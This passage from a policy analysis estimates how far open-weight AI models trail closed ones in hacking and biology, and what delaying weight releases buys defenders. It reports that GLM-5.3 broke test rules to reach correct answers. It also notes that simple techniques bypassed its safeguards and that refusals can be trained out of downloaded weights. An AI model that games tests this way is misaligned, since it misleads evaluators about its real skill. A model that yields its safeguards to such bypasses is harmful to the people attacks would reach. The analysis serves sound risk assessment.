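AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together later in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

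The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets partial credit for progress toward an exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code the attacker chooses, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

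Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. GLM-5.3's score is more than twice GLM-5.2's, although different testers may have set up the benchmark differently.

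In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared models on a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that includes only cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Lee and Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month and a half. Counting back from the release of the weights instead gives a lag of about five months. Both that figure and Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months are within AISI's range.

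The best open-weight model in early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind in general capability, according to Raschka. It came out after Epoch's cyber estimate. If it is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, the cyber lag had grown to about eight months by early December.

### Has an open-weight model matched the April 2026 models?

Two closed models improved sharply on earlier ones in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026) and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter tasks. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

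Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The public could use other closed models with similar skill, such as GPT-5.5, but only with the developers' safeguards in place. A comparable open-weight model would give most people their first access to this level of skill without such safeguards.

The table compares the two April models with the best open-weight result on each of three tests.

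| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and reproducing flaws) | 83.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% (GLM-5.3) |
| Epoch's cyber index | 165 | 162 | 160 (GLM-5.3) |
| The Last Ones, full attacks in 10 runs | 3 | 2 | 1 (Kimi K3) |

GLM-5.3 beats both April models on CyberGym, but Z.ai reported that score itself. The other two scores also come from the models' developers, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects test results. On the broader index, GLM-5.3 is slightly behind both models. Epoch AI warns that some scores on this index come from only a few tests, so GLM-5.3's two-point gap with GPT-5.5 may not mean much.

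Ten runs are too few to tell the models apart on The Last Ones. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would complete the attack once or not at all in 38% of ten-run experiments. Kimi K3 may therefore be as good as GPT-5.5 at this task, or much worse.

Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concludes that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking capabilities available to malicious users. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the same results as close to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic has an interest in warning about models from Z.ai, a competitor, but also in making its own model look unique.

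GLM-5.3's scores may also overstate its skills. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but break the rules in other tests. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have.

By early December 2026, an open-weight model had probably come close to the April models on cyber tasks and may have equalled GPT-5.5, though no independent test shows an open-weight model clearly ahead of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. Open-weight models caught up much faster than the old trend would have predicted. If they had stayed 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match a model seven months ahead of it.

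Closed models improved over the same months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index in October, 11 points above GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken over a better-protected simulated network in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

### Why can the cyber lag differ from the general lag?

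Open-weight models' lag behind closed models can be shorter or longer in cyber capabilities than in general ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, while its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In contrast, Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests but was far behind them at building exploits.

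Part of the difference comes from which skills developers choose to train. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, and it scored well above Kimi K3, a model almost nine times its size, on ExploitBench. A single developer can therefore shorten the lag by months by concentrating on a dangerous skill, without much change in general capability.

Distillation may also work less well for hacking, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results. Closed developers block many requests for exploits and keep some of their best cyber models for approved customers, so a competitor that trains on their answers would collect few good examples. But GLM-5.3 came out only a month after Kimi K3, so whatever held Kimi K3 back did not hold back every open-weight developer.

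Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. If each step of an attack succeeds with probability p and the model cannot recover from a failure, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

A model with a 98% chance of success at each step completes the 32-step attack 52% of the time, while one with a 95% chance completes it only 19% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of small differences in reliability. But it helps explain how an open-weight model could be four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on long ones.

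Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the gap was smaller in basic security knowledge than in the ability to keep a long operation on track. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some early in 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular saw solve any. But Kimi K3 found no verified attack on the real software and hardware in Irregular's hardest suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, solved 63% of the easy challenges in that suite and 39% of the hard ones.

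Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, interprets the larger gap on long tasks as a sign that open-weight models generalize less well than their test scores suggest. That may be right, but developers can also train models directly on long tasks. The gap on The Last Ones shrank from one open-weight release to the next. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 in June, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in July.

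### What is known about biology?

There is too little evidence on biology to estimate a lag in months. The most direct test of an open-weight model was on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, as a malicious user might. That version still did worse than o3, a closed model from April 2025, and OpenAI judged that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do. This suggests a lag of at least three and a half months at the time, for one model from one developer.

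Written tests also cannot show whether a model helps someone do laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, as American firms discovered when they tried to make German dyes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

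About four people in the AI group (5%) and five in the internet group (7%) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

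The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The internet group had five successes, and the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might get more or less help from the same model.

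The result is also weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models matched o3 in July 2025 and GPT-5 in January 2026. If their biology skills developed at a similar pace, they reached the level of the models in the trial by early 2026 and have since passed it. Later models may give better advice when an experiment fails, which is when a novice needs the most help, but they still can't do the physical lab work. A second trial with newer models could therefore find a large effect or again very little.

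### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

The developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users because every request passes through its computers. Requests to a downloaded model stay on the user's computer, so the developer can't see them and has no account to ban.

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. They can often remove the refusals too, by training the model a little more.

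Open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks but usually agreed after a few more attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack that AISI and CAISI requested.

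A developer can delete a released model's files from its website, and a court may order other websites to do the same. But neither can delete the copies on private computers, and anyone with a copy can upload the model again. Releasing a version with stronger safeguards doesn't help either, because a person who wants to misuse the model can keep the old one. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a model based on tests done beforehand, which may miss abilities that users discover later.

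Hosts still have some control over the use of very large models. Few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3, so most of its users depend on a host, which could monitor them or shut off their access. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that was best at hacking in October, is much easier to run privately. It has 320 billion parameters, and with the same compression as Kimi K3, its weights would need about 170 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,500. A small company or a wealthy hobbyist could afford the hardware for that.

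Developers can try to make the weights themselves safer, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI thinks that combining several such measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none guarantees safety. These measures would be especially hard to apply to hacking, because a model needs largely the same knowledge to fix a flaw as to exploit one.

### What stands between capability and harm?

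A model that can write an exploit has not harmed anyone. Someone has to want to use it, have the skill and equipment to do so, and get past the victim's defences. A simple way to think about this is

successful attackers = people with intent × share with the skill × share with the equipment × share who get past the defences

Suppose 1,000 people want to attack companies, 1% of them have the skill, 90% have the equipment, and 10% of those who try succeed. About one attacker would succeed. If a freely available model raised the share with the skill to 20%, 18 would succeed. If only 2% had the equipment, as might be the case for biological weapons, both numbers would be 45 times smaller. The factors are not really independent, since a capable model may also help attackers get past defences or help defenders improve them.

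Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that these barriers hold. He says GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, yet there was little public evidence of major harm more than a month after its weights came out. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. A criminal with an exploit that steals files through a browser, for example, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

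Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who favours keeping dangerous capabilities closed, replies that attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't replace its software that quickly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates.

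A month without visible disaster is also weak evidence, because victims may not notice an intrusion or may keep it quiet, and criminals need time to adopt a new tool. Lambert became less confident in late October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". He still largely holds his view but now expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry. However, defenders disclose flaws to get them fixed, so the number of disclosures measures how many flaws people found, not how much damage attackers did. Closed models can also find such flaws, so nobody can say how much of the wave came from open weights.

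The argument that capable agents remove the barriers is mostly about skill. Earlier models could explain a technique, but a person had to carry it out. An agent can carry out the attack itself, detect when a step fails and try something else. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one full success that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. A person who could never have completed the 32 steps alone would only need to start the agent and pay for the computing.

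Low reliability offers little protection if attempts are cheap. At the $85 that AISI reported for a run with Opus, an agent that succeeded once in ten runs would cost $850 per success, probably less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost. In The Last Ones, however, nobody is watching the network and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, failed attempts might alert the security team before one succeeded, though many small businesses, schools and clinics have no security team.

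AISI's newer Zero Energy network partly addresses this objection, because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. So far only closed models have solved it, and AISI tested them with their safeguards switched off. If open-weight models reach the same level, good basic security will protect less well against them than it did against Kimi K3.

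Agents lower the barrier to biological attacks less than the barrier to cyberattacks. A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, and an agent can do nearly all the work through them. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment, a place to work and hands-on laboratory skill, and suppliers and neighbours may notice. An agent can give advice on these problems but can't solve most of them from a computer. So an open-weight model equally expert in both fields would probably increase the number of successful cyberattacks first. But a single successful biological attack could do far more damage, so a much smaller increase in its probability could matter as much.

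## How should a forecaster use these lags?

To estimate when a dangerous capability will be widely available, a forecaster can start from a date and add two delays:

date of wide availability = date a closed model first has the capability + open-weight lag + access time

The access time lasts from the release of the weights until the people the forecaster is worried about can run the model. For a criminal group that rents servers, it may be a few days. Someone with one gaming computer may have to wait until a developer makes a much smaller model with the same ability.

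All three terms are uncertain, so each should be a range. But adding the low ends together and the high ends together makes the total too wide, because the two delays are unlikely to be both very short or both very long. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the lag is 4.5 to 9.5 months, and an 80% chance that the access time is 1 to 5 months. Adding the ends gives 5.5 to 14.5 months. If the two delays are independent and follow bell curves, the 80% range for their sum is

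(7 + 3) ± √(2.5² + 2²) = 10 ± 3.2 months

or about 7 to 13 months. The true range may be narrower still, since a huge model may catch up sooner than a small one but take longer to reach ordinary computers.

### Setting each range

If a closed model already has the capability, the forecaster can look up its release date. If none does, the forecaster has to predict that date too, and it will often be the largest uncertainty in the sum.

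The capability will have existed privately for some time before its public release, as GPT-4's did for 218 days. During that time a thief could steal the model, and its developer could warn people about what was coming. But researchers measure the open-weight lag from one public release to another, so a forecaster who adds that lag to the date the capability first existed privately will predict a matching open-weight model too early.

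A forecaster should take the lag from tests of the capability being forecast. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026 and 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and it warns against applying these results to other capabilities. Nobody has measured a lag for biology, so a forecaster has to start from the lag in general capability and widen the range. Open-weight models took between 116 and 286 days to match the leading closed models on Epoch AI's general index. *How far behind are open models?*, the forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found lags of up to ten months on tests with private questions.

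An experiment with GLM-5.3 gives some idea of the access time for hacking. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model attacked Firefox by working backward from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

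But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after about the same spending. A team with money and expertise could therefore carry out a serious attack within about two months of the model's release. A lone amateur might have needed more time or someone else's tools.

### The April 2026 jump in hacking skill

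Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month. The table shows when different estimates of the lag would have predicted an open-weight model of similar skill.

| Evidence for the lag | Lag | Predicted match |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of two open-weight models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| AISI's tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
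| Waits on Epoch's general index | 116 to 286 days | August 2026 to January 2027 |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic consider GLM-5.3 the same kind of model. If they are right, the lag was near the low end of the 4-to-7-month range and below the 6-to-10-month range.

The answer changes if a match requires an open-weight model to do at least as well as Mythos Preview in independent tests. By that standard, the 4-to-7-month range ended in November without a match, and the 6-to-10-month range still had over two months left in early December. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 was above March's GPT-5.4 but still slightly below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3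 completed 3 of the security company Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed models.

The match may have happened without anyone confirming it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and Ament and colleagues thought early benchmark results showed it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

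A forecaster should therefore define a match before making the prediction, including which test counts and who runs it. Even with a precise definition, a small test can give a misleading result. Suppose the forecast is that an open-weight model will equal Mythos Preview's three full attacks in ten runs of The Last Ones. A model with a true success rate of 30% would complete at least three only 62% of the time.

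### Are jumps harder to match?

AISI warned in July that its lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. If a jump depends on a secret method or a huge training budget, competitors may take longer to match it than a lag measured during steady progress suggests, because they can't match it by continuing what they were doing.

This jump seems to have been easier to copy than that. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June. All the improvement came from further training, and hacking skill grew faster than the company had expected. So a developer can match a jump within two months of its previous release, without training a new base model, and may be surprised by the result. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organization with enough skill and computing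 power could have tried something similar.

Irregular's multi-stage scenarios are a second case. Irregular saw Kimi K3 begin to solve them in the summer of 2026, a few months after the first closed models did, which is roughly the usual lag.

Two cases from the same year and field are evidence against assuming that a jump gives defenders much more time, but they are not enough to show that open-weight models match jumps as fast as ordinary improvements. A sensible forecast would keep the usual lag as its middle estimate and widen the range on both sides, since the next jump may depend on something that competitors cannot reproduce as easily.

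### The prediction for December 3

Predicting how the lag itself will change is riskier. In June 2026, Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around December 3, 2026. Dborin doubted this result after repeating the calculation on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks, where the average lag was just under five months and had hardly changed.

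On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index rather than the one in Dborin's plot, so this doesn't test the prediction exactly. But 93 days is far enough from zero that the choice of index probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Assuming a constant lag of five months would have worked better on that day, with an error of about two months instead of three. A month earlier, the falling line would have been closer, since the lag was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4. Because the lag drops with each strong release and then grows again, a forecaster should compare methods over many dates.

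Continuing the line for another month would also have taken the lag below zero, putting open-weight models ahead of closed ones. Competitors who catch up partly by learning from the leader have less to learn as they get closer, so the lag is unlikely to keep falling at a constant rate.

Dborin's average lag stayed flat while the lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two and the lag on most other benchmarks grew moderately. That average, just under five months, was a better guide than the coding lag to when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview at hacking. Hacking depends heavily on understanding code, but a forecaster using the coding lag would have predicted a match by early June, almost three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Results on even a closely related skill can be a poor substitute for tests of the capability itself.

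### Which historical cases apply?

No single historical case is a good model for the whole sum. The table lists the closest cases for each part.

| What the forecaster wants to estimate | Closest cases | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of an experienced AI developer | Copies of unpatented products | Competitors needed no permission but had to work out how to build the product |
| Lag of a newcomer to AI | German dyes in the United States | Firms had the patents but little experience |
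| Access time for hacking | Transistors that companies bought from a licensee | Users received a working product |
| Access time for laboratory work | German dyes and medicines | Users still needed equipment and practice |
| Adoption by hospitals and utilities | Steam engines and factory machinery | Buyers had to pay at the start and change how they worked |

Patent expiry is a poor comparison for the open-weight lag because competitors can prepare for a known expiry date, whereas nobody knows in advance when a closed model's lead will end.

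Copies of unpatented products are a closer comparison to AI, but forecasters have little need for them because they have direct measurements of how long AI developers take to match each other's models. In the Yale survey, duplicating a major unpatented product took more than a year in most industries. A forecaster who applied that figure to AI in 2026 would have expected GLM-5.3 in the spring of 2027 or later.

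History is more useful for estimating how quickly defenders will adopt new tools, since there is less evidence from AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in fields where errors can endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One reason is that tools can fail in unexpected ways. Epic's sepsis prediction tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

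These delays apply much less to attackers, who do not have to prove that a tool is safe before using it. A forecast of when criminals will adopt an open-weight model will be far too late if it is based on the steam engine. Hospitals will probably take longer to strengthen their security than semaglutide took to spread in India.

### If releases stop, chips become scarcer or a model leaks

If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, the lag would initially grow by almost three months, so a forecast of 4 to 7 months would become about 7 to 10. If every developer stopped, new capabilities would reach the public only through leaks. Neither change would affect the date when GLM-5.3's level of hacking skill became public, because people have already downloaded that model.

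Developers can also release a model's weights and still restrict their use. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence places commercial obligations on larger companies that want to host Kimi K3. This may reduce the number of legitimate hosts, though criminals can ignore the licence.

Tighter limits on chips would affect mainly the developers who train open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The model of Pilz and colleagues, in which a follower waits until falling costs bring a capability within its budget, gives the effect of a further cut:

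added wait in years = ln(old budget / new budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

Here the budget is the amount of computing the developer can use. A restriction that halves it adds about eight months to the lag if the cost of a given capability falls threefold a year, four months if it falls tenfold, and two months if it falls sixtyfold. The calculation assumes the developer can't make up for lost chips through smuggling, rented computers or more distillation, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

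A leak would end the lag on the day someone posted the weights online, possibly before the developer had released the model. A small chance of a leak barely changes the most likely date of wide availability. But if there is a 3% chance that a model leaks in its first month, the chance that it is widely available by the end of that month rises from almost zero to about 3%, and governments may want to plan for that.

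Theft does not necessarily make a capability widely available. A government that stole a model's weights might keep them secret, in which case only one additional dangerous user would gain the capability.

Lambert argues that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expects security incidents would have increased, but that the result would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. If he is right, the four or five months before GLM-5.3 came out were worth less than Anthropic believed.

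### What does a longer exclusive period buy?

Defenders have a preparation window between a capability's first appearance and its availability without safeguards, and a longer exclusive period lengthens that window. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls it an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, and argues that governments should make the most of it instead of trying to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous AI.

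Toner's main reason is that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. If its cost falls tenfold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train now will cost $1 million in three years. To stop such a model from becoming widely available, a government would have to monitor more and more people, including those with less and less computing power. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because of the traces in the soil.

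Toner does not reject all restrictions. Export controls may limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, which matters if the aim is to slow frontier development. But they cannot prevent someone from running a downloaded model on eight chips.

She suggests that developers could lengthen the window by delaying open releases, and that researchers could lengthen it by getting better at predicting dangerous capabilities. An early warning may help more than a delay. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable systems and the open-weight lag is 6 months. A 3-month delay would still leave it 9 months short, while a warning 12 months before the capability appears would give it enough time.

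But early warnings can be wrong. Toner thought the warning for AI models that help novices create known pathogens had already arrived, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Yet mid-2025 models made no significant difference in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Preparing too early costs money, but some of the measures Toner lists, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease, would also help in a natural pandemic.

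She also accepts that the window may be too short. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have almost no time to respond.

The value of a window depends on how quickly defenders work during it. Suppose they fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws in important software each month. They will have fixed 41% after five months and 57% after eight. If they fixed 20% a month instead, they would reach 67% in five months, so doubling their speed would help more than extending the window from five months to eight.

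### Who gets the model first?

Developers can use the window to give defenders access before attackers get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Z.ai did something similar on a smaller scale. Axios reports that the company let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before it released the weights. This early access lasted two weeks, about a tenth of the time between Mythos Preview's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

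Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until they receive a fix, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox this way. If defenders publish fixes faster than users receive them, an early-access program can temporarily help attackers who have a capable open-weight model. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an exploit.

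Developers can still restrict models that are well ahead of anything the public can download. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it was already too late for restrictions, in the same week that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance called on organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren was right that open-weight models were advancing, but GLM-5.2, the best of them at hacking then, reached only step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones. Defenders still had about two months before GLM-5.3, and the argument applies only to a particular level of skill.

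Staged access also lets a company decide who gets advanced defensive tools first. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that these tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed developers. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this view, but the concern is real, because a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be less likely to get early access than a large software company. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that leading developers can change global security faster than governments and international organizations can write rules for them.

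In 2026, competition limited this power. By the summer, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models complete The Last Ones, so a defender whom one company refused might have been able to use another's model. But the public versions had safeguards, which may also block legitimate security work. And when one company is several months ahead of the others, defenders it refuses can't get a comparable model elsewhere. A government could choose who gets early access instead. That would move the power to the government and might give its own hackers an advantage.

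### When is it worth withholding weights?

Open weights give defenders more independence. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their needs and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that restrictions prevent these uses along with the harmful ones, and that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

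The main argument for withholding weights is that a developer cannot take a model back if it finds a serious danger after release. If it instead waits three months and finds no serious danger, the public loses three months of benefits. This justifies a short delay when the developer is unsure what its model can do.

But a delay by one developer stops helping once another releases a similar model. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3's weights, and if Kimi K3.1 Pro is equally good at hacking, the public would have had to wait until November 4 for a model with that ability, a delay of about ten weeks. Defenders could have fixed many flaws in that time, but withholding GLM-5.3 for another year would have added little. A longer delay would require most of the leading open-weight developers to cooperate, and each of them could gain users by releasing first.

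### Could resilience replace restrictions?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how soon it affects society. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform institutions. The short open-weight lag supports this recommendation, because better backups, faster security updates and disease monitoring help regardless of who has the model.

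Strict controls would also require a large, sustained effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Training a leading AI model has a similar physical bottleneck in the chips it needs, but no such bottleneck limits the spread of a model's weights once someone has published them.

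However, organizations that change slowly will also be slow to defend themselves. If change is as slow as Kapoor and colleagues expect, many defenders will not be ready when the weights come out, which may make a delay more valuable.

Resilience is also hard to fund. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of preparation spread across society while the costs fall on a few organizations, so they invest too little. For example, a company that pays to secure a free program protects everyone who uses it, including competitors. Mengesha suggests that companies and governments commit in advance to how they will respond to an incident, agree on shared procedures and set up permanent places to coordinate, as they do for nuclear safety and pandemics.

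Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which is more convincing than treating the two as alternatives. Supporters of each approach may also disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who argue for nonproliferation turn out, when she questions them, to want open releases delayed by only a year or two so that defenders have time to adapt. She also wants some delay, so the remaining dispute is over how long it should last and who should decide.

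The value of a delay may differ between hacking and biology. Software companies can fix a known flaw within days or weeks, so even ten more weeks can be useful. A universal flu vaccine or a large stockpile of protective equipment would take much longer, so work on them has to begin well before a dangerous model exists. In biology, a delay in releasing weights would be easier to justify if it lasted until a particular defence was ready, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order.
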